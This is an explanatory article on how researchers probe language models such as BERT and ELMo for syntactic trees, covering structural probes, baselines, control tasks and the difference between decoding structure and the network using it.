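# What probing for hierarchical structure teaches about validating interpretability claims

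## What does it mean to say that a network represents a tree?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, using arithmetic whose settings it learned from examples. The networks behind modern language software learned mostly from raw text. Nobody gave them rules of grammar, yet they produce grammatical sentences. Linguists describe such sentences with trees, which are diagrams that show how the words depend on one another. Since 2019 many researchers have asked whether these networks work out trees on their own. Their main tool is the *probe*, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the numbers inside a network, without changing the network. Other researchers have asked the same question about networks that process images, where a tree describes how parts make up objects.

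Probing is one method of interpretability, the effort to understand what networks compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the aims of studying a network's internal mechanisms are to evaluate, predict and control its behaviour. Trees are a convenient test case for this work because linguists have already drawn them by hand for large collections of sentences, so researchers can check a probe's output against those trees.

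### Activations and layers

A network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (Linzen and Baroni, 2020, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*). The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. To handle language, the network first replaces each word with a stored vector, or list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In Linzen and Baroni's toy example, "table" is (1, 2.5, 3) and "desk" is (1.2, 2.5, 2.8), while "dog" is further away, at (2.1, −3, 4). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries.

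The word "dog" starts with the same stored vector in every sentence. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then updates every word's vector with information from other words, through a mechanism called attention. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes for one word (or one patch of an image) at one layer. A six-word sentence in a twelve-layer network therefore has 72 activations, if each word counts as one unit. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats an activation as something that the layers below produce and the layers above use to compute the output. If the network represents a tree, the tree must be somewhere in these activations.

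What an activation can contain depends on how the network learned. A *masked model* such as Google's BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. A *next-word model* such as OpenAI's GPT series learns to predict each word from the words before it. In the sentence "The dog near the cats barks", BERT's activation at "dog" can carry information about "barks", but GPT's cannot, because "barks" comes later. Anything GPT computes about the link between the two words must therefore appear at "barks" or after it. Much of what researchers know about syntax in transformers comes from masked models. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles and found that 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants, although next-word models have dominated the newer work.

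### Dependency, constituency and part-whole trees

A tree is a set of points, or nodes, that edges connect in such a way that exactly one path runs between any two of them. One node is the root. In a *dependency tree* the nodes are the words themselves. The main verb is usually the root, and every other word hangs from the word it modifies or completes, its head. For the example sentence:

```
barks
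└── dog
    ├── The
    └── near
        └── cats
            └── the
```

*Tree depth* is the number of edges between a node and the root, so "barks" has depth 0, "dog" has depth 1, and "cats" has depth 3. *Tree distance* is the number of edges on the path between two nodes (*A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, 2021).

The drawing follows a traditional convention in which a preposition heads its phrase, but not all linguists use it. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, contrast this convention with the Universal Dependencies scheme, which makes content words the heads. Under that scheme, "cats" attaches directly to "dog", and "near" attaches to "cats". The table gives the distances between words in both trees, alongside their distances in word order, where neighbouring words are one step apart.

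| Pair of words | Distance in word order | Tree distance, preposition as head | Tree distance, noun as head |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog – barks | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| cats – barks | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| near – barks | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| dog – cats | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| near – cats | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| second "the" – barks | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The first two rows matter most. The subject of "barks" is "dog", which is four words back but only one edge away in the tree under either convention. "Cats" is right next to "barks" but is not its subject.

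A *constituency tree* groups words into nested phrases instead of linking them to each other. Its lowest nodes are the words, and its higher nodes are the phrases. In "The dog near the cats barks", the phrase "the cats" is part of "near the cats", which is part of "The dog near the cats", which combines with "barks" to form the sentence. Software can convert one kind of tree into the other, though Kulmizev and Nivre warn that the conversion usually relies on rules of thumb and loses information.

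A *part-whole tree* describes how a scene divides into objects and their parts, much as a constituency tree describes how a sentence divides into phrases. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, gives the example of a nostril that belongs to a nose, which belongs to a face, which belongs to a person. He points out that the tree differs from image to image, which is awkward for a network. An ordinary program can allocate new memory for each node and connect the nodes with pointers. A network has the same units and connections for every image, so it cannot assign a group of units to "this nose" on the spot. Sentences pose the same problem. A tree could therefore only exist in a network as a pattern among the activations, such as which of them lie close together, rather than as an explicit data structure, and detecting that pattern requires some method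 of measurement.

### What correct agreement suggests

Researchers can test a network's outputs before examining its internals. An English verb in the present tense agrees with its subject: the dog barks, the dogs bark. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this rule to test neural networks. For example, a researcher can give a next-word model the words "The dog near the cats" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "barks" and "bark". The plural noun "cats" is an *attractor*, a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and could lead the model to choose the wrong form. A noun is the subject because of its position in the tree, not its position in the string, so a network that consistently resists attractors behaves as if it had worked out at least part of the tree.

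But simpler rules give the same answers. Linzen and Baroni note that in the great majority of English sentences the subject noun is also the nearest noun before the verb, so "copy the nearest noun" does very well on ordinary text. That rule fails on the example sentence, but "copy the first noun" still picks "dog" without any tree. The first-noun rule fails on "Near the cats the dog barks", but "copy the first noun that does not come after a preposition" handles both sentences. This third rule fails on a sentence like "The dog that the cats chase barks", where it would turn "chase" into "chases". Harder sentences rule out more of these shortcuts, but no single sentence rules out all of them.

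Kulmizev and Nivre also point out that English agreement is usually a choice between two forms, so guessing scores 50%. They add that agreement is just one of the surface marks of a language's structure, so a network may be sensitive to it without having learned the grammar. Even a network that finds the subject by its place in the tree needs only the edge between "dog" and "barks" to choose the verb, so it could pass every agreement test without representing where "near" belongs.

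### Four claims in one sentence

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, describe the usual inference that a model encodes syntax if a probe recovers syntactic structure well from its activations. This inference conflates four claims.

1. The tree is decodable: a probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline does.
2. The activations, and not the probe, account for the decoding.
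3. What the probe decodes is the tree, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
4. The network uses the tree: when a researcher changes the encoding, the output changes in the way the new tree implies.

Being able to decode a tree from a network means little without a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which can't be answered without a comparison. For trees, a crude baseline ignores the network and joins each word to its neighbour. On "The dog near the cats barks", this gets three of the five edges right (The–dog, dog–near, the–cats). A probe that recovers 60% of the edges in such a sentence does no better than this baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network represents the tree.

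Even when a probe beats the baseline, the probe may be doing the parsing itself. Imagine a network whose activations record only which word stands at each position. A large and flexible probe, trained on tens of thousands of hand-drawn trees, could learn for itself that an article attaches to the noun after it and a preposition to some noun before it. It would then draw good trees for new sentences, and the tree would count as decodable, though the network had done none of the parsing. This can happen because the words of a sentence largely determine its tree, so any activations that preserve the words preserve that information too. We therefore need to ask how much work is left for the probe. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between information and a usable format, with the eye as its example. Signals from the retina contain the identity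 of an object, but the brain has to process them much further before that identity is easy to read off. This is one reason many researchers prefer very simple probes, such as the *structural probe*, a linear map under which squared distances between activations approximate tree distances.

Even when a probe is simple and its accuracy comes from the activations, it may have found something other than a tree. A network might compute, for each word, a summary of the words that usually appear near it. Because dogs bark and cats do not, the activations at "dog" and "barks" would lie close together, and a simple probe would draw the correct edge between them. The probe would add almost nothing to what the network computed, but it would be reading word association rather than syntax. Given "The cats near the dog bark", the same probe would attach "bark" to "dog". *Probing Syntax in Large Language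 Models* (2025) examines whether syntactic probes identify abstract syntax or rely on heuristic and statistical factors. A probe may also be relying on distance in word order, since linked words are often adjacent. Kulmizev and Nivre ask whether a high score on one annotation scheme shows that the network encodes that scheme's trees, when a rival scheme might be just as easy to decode.

Finally, a network could pass all of this and still not use the tree. Suppose its sixth layer contains the complete, correct tree, in a form that the simplest probe can read for any choice of words, but every later layer gives those entries a weight of zero. The network instead picks its verbs by making them agree with the first noun. For "The dog near the cats" it predicts "barks", which is correct, but the tree played no part in the prediction. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*,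 distinguishes this possibility from the worry that probes learn the task themselves. The two problems need different remedies, because a control on the probe cannot show whether later layers use the information the probe reads.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a network "uses" a label if one looks at its probabilities but not if one looks at its answers. Let the label Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the network's last activation be exactly Z. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, then outputs the answer with the higher score. Since Z − 2 is either −2 or −1, the output is always 0. A probe can therefore recover the label perfectly even though the label never affects the answer. But when a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, the probability of answer 1 rises from about 12%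 to about 27% as Z goes from 0 to 1. Anyone who claims that a network uses a label therefore has to name the output they mean.

Researchers also have to name the change they expect, because damaging an activation often spoils the output for reasons unrelated to trees. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance, meaning that interfering with a component alters behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does. In the example sentence, changing the encoding only to make "cats" the subject should switch the network's verb from "barks" to "bark".

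### Why use matters

Part of the disagreement over whether networks represent trees is about the word "represent". Baker and colleagues sort its meanings into three levels: an internal state may carry information, carry it in a usable form, or play a part in the network's behaviour. They do not rank these levels, because different research projects need different ones. Someone who wants to use BERT's activations to build a parser needs only the information in a convenient form, but someone who wants to know what the network itself will do also needs to know whether the state plays a part in its behaviour.

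The imagined network with the unread tree will choose the wrong verb after "Near the cats the dog", where the first noun is plural, even though the probe recovers a flawless tree. A researcher who took the probe's success to explain how the network chooses verbs would have predicted the correct verb. Errors are just as hard to explain if the network doesn't use the tree. Harding makes the possibility of *misrepresentation* a separate criterion. If a network relies on an encoded property, then a wrong encoding should lead later layers to treat the input as if it had a property it lacks. Saying that the network wrote "bark" because it took "cats" for the subject explains the mistake only if the verb depends on the encoded subject.

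The difference between encoding information and using it matters more when researchers edit a network, because editing an encoding that no later layer uses does not change the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places decodability and use on different rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Decodability is an association and use is the effect of an intervention, so evidence of decodability does not establish use. The paper's running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. But the layer may not compute refusal, and changing it may not make the model refuse more often. A safety team monitoring that layer could be tracking a signal that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

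Only interventions, in which a researcher alters activations and observes the output, give direct evidence of whether a network uses tree structure. Most studies of syntax still don't include them; Graichen and colleagues found interventional methods in just 19% of those they examined.

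## How is a tree read out of a network's activations?

If a network holds a tree only as a pattern among its activations, a researcher must first guess what kind of pattern to look for. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, guessed that words close together in the tree have activations that are close together, once the parts of the activations unrelated to syntax are ignored. Their structural probe tests this guess, and many later attempts to read trees from language models use or modify it.

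### Storing a tree as distances

A tree contains the same information as a table of the distances between its words, where distance is the number of edges separating two words. The tree can be redrawn from the table by connecting each pair at distance 1. A network could therefore store a tree by placing the words at points in space whose distances from each other reflect those in the table.

Take four words from "The dog near the cats barks", and let nouns head their phrases, so that "dog" hangs from "barks", "cats" from "dog" and "near" from "cats". Suppose their activations are:

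- barks (0, 0, 0)
- dog (1, 0, 0)
- cats (1, 1, 0)
- near (1, 1, 1)

To get the squared distance between two words, subtract one activation from the other, square each entry and add up the results.

| Pair of words | Difference | Squared distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog – barks | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats – dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| near – cats | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| cats – barks | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
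| near – dog | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| near – barks | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The two right-hand columns agree for every pair. Connecting the three pairs at distance 1 gives barks–dog–cats–near, which is the correct tree.

This works because each edge is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps. Getting from "barks" to "near" takes three steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that the same construction works for any tree. The root goes at the origin, and every other word goes one unit from its head, in a direction that no other edge uses. A tree of n words needs n − 1 directions, one for each edge.

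Unsquared distance fails when a word has three neighbours. In the full sentence, "dog" has edges to "barks", "cats" and its article "The". "Barks" and "The" should both be 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other, which is only possible if the three words lie on a straight line with "dog" in the middle. The same reasoning puts "barks", "dog" and "cats" on a straight line. "The" and "cats" must then be at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree. Squared distance avoids this problem because "The" can be placed in a direction from "dog" that is perpendicular to the other edges, at a squared distance of 2 from both "barks" and "cats".

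Hewitt and Manning found by trial that squared distances fitted better but left the reason as an open question, which the proof answers. It also seems plausible that a network could learn this arrangement, because the directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. With 1,024 dimensions, random unit steps would put words three edges apart at a squared distance of 3, give or take about 0.1. A network could therefore build a good approximation by giving each word its head's position plus an arbitrary step, without coordinating the steps across the sentence. Experiments would be needed to show whether any real network does this.

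### The linear map

Real activations also carry a word's meaning, its position and much else. Suppose the four activations above have a fourth entry, which is 5 for words that name animals and 0 for other words. The squared distance between "dog" and "barks" rises from 1 to 26, as does the one between "cats" and "near", while the one between "near" and "barks" stays at 3. Judged by distance, "near" now seems to belong with "barks". The first three entries still encode the tree, but distances computed from all four no longer match it.

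The structural probe therefore multiplies every activation by a matrix B before measuring distances. Each row of B is a list of weights, and it produces one number, a weighted sum of the activation's entries. In the example, three rows that copy the first three entries and ignore the fourth are enough. In a real network the relevant directions need not line up with single entries, so the rows usually mix many of them. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of words i and j, the predicted tree distance is

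‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where the double bars and the exponent mean "square the entries and add them up". The numbers in B are the probe's only parameters. One B has to serve for every pair of words in every sentence, which makes this a strict hypothesis about how the network arranges its activations.

Researchers find B by training on sentences with known trees. For a sentence of n words, training reduces

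(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where d(i, j) is the true tree distance and the sum runs over all pairs of words. In the example, the animal entry causes an error of 25 for four of the six pairs, or 100 in total, and the error falls to zero once B ignores that entry. A sentence of n words has n² pairs, counting both orders, so dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating the training.

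Distances show that "dog" and "barks" are neighbours but not which of them is the head. The deeper of two neighbouring words is the dependent, so Hewitt and Manning's second matrix, the depth probe, can settle the direction. It is trained so that the squared length of a word's vector, ‖Bhᵢ‖², approximates the word's depth in the tree. The activations in the example have squared lengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are the correct depths. The distance probe can't supply these lengths, because shifting all the vectors by the same amount changes their lengths but not the distances between them. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the two probes in an algorithm that outputs a tree with directed edges.

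### From distances to a score

For real sentences, the predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so a researcher can't just connect the pairs of words at distance 1. The usual solution is a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of connections that joins all the words with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and connect each pair unless a path already joins the two words. This procedure outputs a tree even if the activations are random numbers, so the output alone is no evidence that the activations encode a tree. The evidence comes from comparing the output with the tree a linguist drew.

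The standard measure is *UUAS* (undirected unlabelled attachment score), the share of the true edges that the predicted tree contains. With the animal entry left in, the procedure first connects "dog" to "cats" (distance 1), then "near" to "barks" (3), and then either "dog" to "barks" or "near" to "cats" (both 26). Either way, it finds two of the three true edges, a UUAS of 67%. All edges have equal weight, so the edge between an article and the noun next to it counts as much as the edge between a subject and a verb separated by a long clause. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore reports a separate score for each grammatical relation.

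Hewitt and Manning used a second measure, distance correlation. For each word, they ranked all the other words by predicted distance and by true distance, and computed how well the rankings agreed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. This measure covers every pair of words, including pairs that aren't directly connected in the tree.

### The 2019 experiment

Hewitt and Manning tested two language models: BERT, in a 12-layer base version and a 24-layer large version, and ELMo, an earlier model whose recurrent layers process words one after another. They took sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text annotated by hand for syntax, and converted the annotations into dependency trees. They trained a separate probe for each layer and scored it on sentences it had not seen in training.

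The four baselines are meant to contain information useful to a parser without being able to parse. One uses no network and connects each word to the next. The other three start from ELMo's stored word vectors, which reflect a word's spelling but not its context.

| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root correctly found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order only | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
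| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Word vectors passed through a randomly weighted network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | **82.5** | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | **0.87** | **90.1** |

The word vectors without context do worse than plain word order. This is unsurprising, because a word that occurs twice in a sentence has the same vector both times, so the probe can't tell the two apart. The randomly weighted network is more informative. It has a recurrent layer the same size as ELMo's but no training, so it mixes information between words arbitrarily. A probe on this network reaches 59.8%, about 11 points more than word order, and most of the trees it produces are chains with simple deviations.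 The same kind of probe scores 17 points higher on ELMo and almost 23 points higher on BERT-large. Since the probes learned from the same trees, that difference must come from what the networks learned from text.

The probe also needs relatively few directions to recover the trees. Hewitt and Manning limited how many it could use by limiting the number of rows in B, and found no further gains beyond 64 or 128 rows, although ELMo and BERT-large activations have 1,024 entries each.

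*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, shows trees from BERT-large for sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stay close together throughout, and mostly do so even when the verb has the wrong form. The trees also contain errors that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb. There are too few examples to tell how common either pattern is.

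The experiment shows that a linear map can decode trees from ELMo and BERT, recovering most edges in new sentences and getting most of the longer distances roughly right. But the comparison with a random network doesn't fully settle how much the probe contributes, because training might only have sorted the words into classes such as nouns and verbs, leaving the probe to learn how those classes attach to each other. Researchers later designed control tasks to measure what a probe can learn on its own. The experiment also gives no evidence that the networks use the trees, since nobody altered the activations.

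BERT's trees also seem to differ from the ideal construction, in which every edge has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues applied the trained probe to BERT-large and found that the average squared length ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. Random error would not vary so regularly with the type of relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT represents something quantitative about each relation that a dependency tree leaves out.

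### The same map, trained as a parser

Dependency parsers existed long before probes, so it is fair to ask why probing needed a new design. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser that uses the same matrix B and distance formula and differs only in its training objective.

The parser's loss is the sum of the predicted distances along the edges of the true tree minus the sum for the minimum spanning tree, and training reduces this loss towards zero. In the example with the animal entry, the true edges add up to 26 + 1 + 26 = 53 and the spanning tree to 1 + 3 + 26 = 30, so the loss is 23. Suppose training shrinks the entry's contribution to each affected distance from 25 to 1. "Dog" and "barks" are then 2 apart, as are "near" and "cats", while "near" and "barks" remain 3 apart. The spanning tree is now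 correct and the loss is zero, so the parser learns nothing more from this sentence, because it only has to put true neighbours nearer than other words. The structural probe continues to adjust B because it has to get every distance right, and four pairs still have an error of 1.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the final layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine, but the average difference shrank to 0.0006 when the researchers converted each method's predictions into a tree and measured distances in that tree. Each method did best on the measure closest to its training objective, so any claim about which finds more syntax in BERT depends on choosing a measure and defending that choice. The researchers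 tentatively prefer UUAS because it is well understood and they see no argument for the alternative.

Hewitt and Manning used distances because they wanted to test the specific claim that the whole tree is present as geometry, even though they expected a more flexible probe to parse better. They also argued that distances depend less than heads do on disputed conventions, such as whether a preposition or a noun heads its phrase, although the choice of convention changes some distances too. A researcher interested in the geometry has reason to use the distance measure, but one who wants to know how many grammatical links are decodable should use UUAS and would do better with the parser. In both cases the score describes a combination of network, training objective and measure.

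The importance of the training objective also affects how to read *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*. Its authors doubted that a network would store syntax in a form that suits linear maps, and they replaced the squared distance D = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with

2 − 2e^(−D/2σ²)

where σ is a constant. The new probe has the same number of parameters. It raised UUAS in all six languages they tried, by between 2.6 points in Basque and 8.4 in Tamil, and they concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. But the new distance always rises when D rises. For any given B, the two formulas rank the word pairs in the same order and so produce the same spanning tree. If one took the matrix that the non-linear probe had learned and put it into the original formula, UUAS would not change. The linear probe could therefore have reached the same scores, and what kept it from doing so was its training.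 Because the new distance can't exceed 2, training puts less weight on distant words and more on neighbours, much as the parser's does. The paper itself offers this as a partial explanation, and the probe's distance correlation was the best in only two of the six languages, which fits.

### What the other variants add

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, made it easier to locate the tree in the activations. Any matrix B combines a rotation, a stretching or shrinking along each axis, and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't affect distances, so they dropped it and trained the first rotation along with one scaling factor per axis. On BERT-large, this orthogonal probe was about as accurate as the original (82.47% against 82.29% UUAS), and most of its scaling factors shrank to nearly zero. The probe needed 189 of the 1,024 directions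 for tree distance and 137 for depth. When the researchers penalised every extra direction, a single direction still gave a correlation of 0.82 with the true depths.

The design also lets several tasks share one rotation, which shows whether they rely on the same directions. Limisiewicz and Mareček compared syntax with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "dog" falls under "animal". In layer 16, distance in the syntactic tree used 126 directions and distance in WordNet used 131, with none in common. Word position used 70 directions and shared 23 of them with syntactic distance. So the probe does not seem to infer trees from categories of meaning, though it might still rely partly on word order. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained probes on randomly generated trees to see how much a probe can memorise. The correlation with random distances was low, at 0.24 for the original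 probe and 0.22 for the orthogonal one.

To test whether the result held beyond English, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on one model in 11 languages. The average UUAS was 76.8%, compared with 52.9% for a version of the model with random attention layers and 47.9% for word order alone. The English score was 80.1%, far above the 58% that the linear probe reached on the same model in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*. The choice of layer probably explains much of the gap, because the 58% comes from the last of the model's 12 layers, and Chi and colleagues found trees easiest to recover at the seventh or eighth.

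They then tested each language with a probe trained only on the other ten. The average fell to 70.4%, still 15.5 points above the average of each language's stronger baseline, though the margin for Chinese was only 7.1 points. The model thus represents syntax in partly the same directions across languages. They also checked whether this overlap depends on shared word order. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it, so they tested probes trained on languages that nearly always use one order on French adjectives of both kinds. Probes trained on adjective-first languages found 84% of the links for French adjectives that come before the noun and 86% for those that come after, so the unfamiliar order did not lower accuracy.

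Chi and colleagues also found that the differences between heads and their dependents, after multiplying by B, formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and adjectival modifier, though the probe hadn't been trained to find them. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) trains a probe to produce such clusters. A structural probe may draw the same tree for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", since it doesn't record which noun is the subject. In the *polar probe*, the distance between two words shows whether an edge connects them, and the angle shows the edge's type. Its training loss is the structural probe's loss plus a term that pushes edges of the same type to point the same way and edges of different types to be perpendicular. To classify a new edge, the probe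 compares it with the average direction of each type. The closest match gives the type, and whether the edge points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

The two goals can conflict. In "the old grey dog", both adjectives modify "dog". If both edges have length 1 and point in exactly the same direction, "old" and "grey" end up at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree. In practice the conflict matters little, since the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's. To test the angles, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two edges of the same type were better aligned than two edges of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%. Activations without any probe scored 80%. They think this is because nouns, verbs and other word classes already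 form clusters, so some of what looks like knowledge of relations may be knowledge of word classes.

A stricter measure counts an edge as correct only if its position, direction and type are all right. By that measure, the polar probe got 70.2% of edges right on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Mistral-7B. BERT-large's lead over two much larger models makes sense because it is a masked model, so its activations for each word can also draw on the words that follow. These scores are averages over ordinary text, and the polar probe does worse on some sentences built to mislead it.

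### Newer models

Llama-2 and Mistral are next-word models from 2023, so these results already extend the 2019 finding to a different kind of model. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* confirmed on the same two models and BERT-large that structural probes find syntactic links far more accurately than methods based on word order or the raw activations. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) extended the measurements to 32 openly available transformers, mainly to compare probe scores with the models' grammatical behaviour.

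By 2026 researchers were using the structural probe routinely. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) keeps the 2019 method, with 64 rows in B, and compares the predicted distance between chosen words across grammatical constructions. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) adds a component that supplies parse trees to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then measures the effect by computing UUAS at every layer on 3,000 Penn Treebank sentences. Trees became easier to recover mainly in the lower and upper layers, and the models also improved on tests of grammatical judgement.

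## Did the probe find the tree or learn to build it?

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on thousands of trees that linguists had drawn by hand, so the probes may have learned to parse sentences instead of recovering trees that the network had built. The probes could parse a sentence only if the activations still contained its words.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that next-word transformers almost always preserve their input completely. The proof uses the squared distance between the activations at the last words of two different texts. This distance varies so regularly with the network's weights that it must be zero either for all possible weights or for a negligible share of them. Some weights give the two texts different activations, so the share must be negligible. A network with randomly drawn weights therefore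 gives the texts different activations with probability one, and training does not undo this. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two texts with the same activation.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

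We can estimate the probe's own contribution by training it on a network that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with recurrent networks. They trained some to predict words, some to translate, some to produce neighbouring sentences and some (*autoencoders*) to reproduce their own input, and they left others with random weights. They then trained probes to label each word of *Wall Street Journal* sentences with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun", or one of 1,327 *supertags*. A supertag also records how a word combines with its neighbours, for instance whether a verb takes an object, so a sentence's supertags nearly determine its tree.

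The table gives the accuracy (%) at each network's best layer, for probes trained on all the labelled sentences and on 1% of them (about 400).

| Source of the labels | Tags, all data | Tags, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Best autoencoder | 93.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 69.8 |
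| Best language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network comes within about 3 points of the best language model on tags and within 8 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying a word and its neighbours from the random activations and memorising which labels went with which combinations. Four hundred sentences contain too few combinations for this to work, and with that little data the untrained network does no better than choosing each word's most frequent label. To check the explanation, they trained other probes to identify a word's neighbours. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' lead on labels cannot come from a better record of the surrounding words.

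A probe trained on all the data does worse on the autoencoder than on the untrained network, but a probe trained on 1% of the data does better on the autoencoder. Changing the number of training examples can therefore reverse a conclusion about which network encodes more syntax.

An untrained baseline shows that training made a difference, but not what the difference was. Even if training had only sorted the words into classes, a probe could do better on the trained network because it could learn from a few examples that articles attach to the next noun. On an untrained network, it would have to learn this separately for "the dog", "the cats" and every other pair.

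Equal scores are also ambiguous, because two probes can reach the same score in different ways. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes for part-of-speech tags on ELMo's second layer and on an untrained layer that they placed on top of ELMo's stored word vectors. The probes scored 96.6% and 96.3%, but the small gap doesn't establish that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang designed another kind of comparison to detect differences in how probes reach their scores.

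### Control tasks and selectivity

A *control task* keeps the network and replaces the labels with random ones that the network cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word, using the same overall frequencies as the real tags, and gave the word that tag everywhere in the training and test sentences. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. Nothing in English text reflects these assignments, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word from its activation and memorising its tag. It has to guess for test words that never occurred in training.

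Dependency edges need a different design, because the answer is the position of a word's head and sentences vary in length. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Here is one possible draw for the example sentence, with prepositions as heads and "The" and "the" counted as one word.

| Word | Real head | Rule drawn for this word | Control answer |
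|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | last word | barks |
| dog | barks | itself | dog |
| near | dog | first word | The |
| the | cats | last word | barks |
| cats | near | itself | cats |

"Barks" is missing because it is the root, which Hewitt and Liang do not score. The control answers do not form a tree, but this does not matter because the probe's answer for each word is scored separately.

*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first layer for probes that differed in flexibility. A linear probe scores each tag with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A bilinear probe scores each candidate head by multiplying entries of the word's activation by entries of the candidate's and taking a weighted sum of the products. A probe with a hidden layer, which has 1,000 units by default, can learn non-linear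 rules.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | One hidden layer, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

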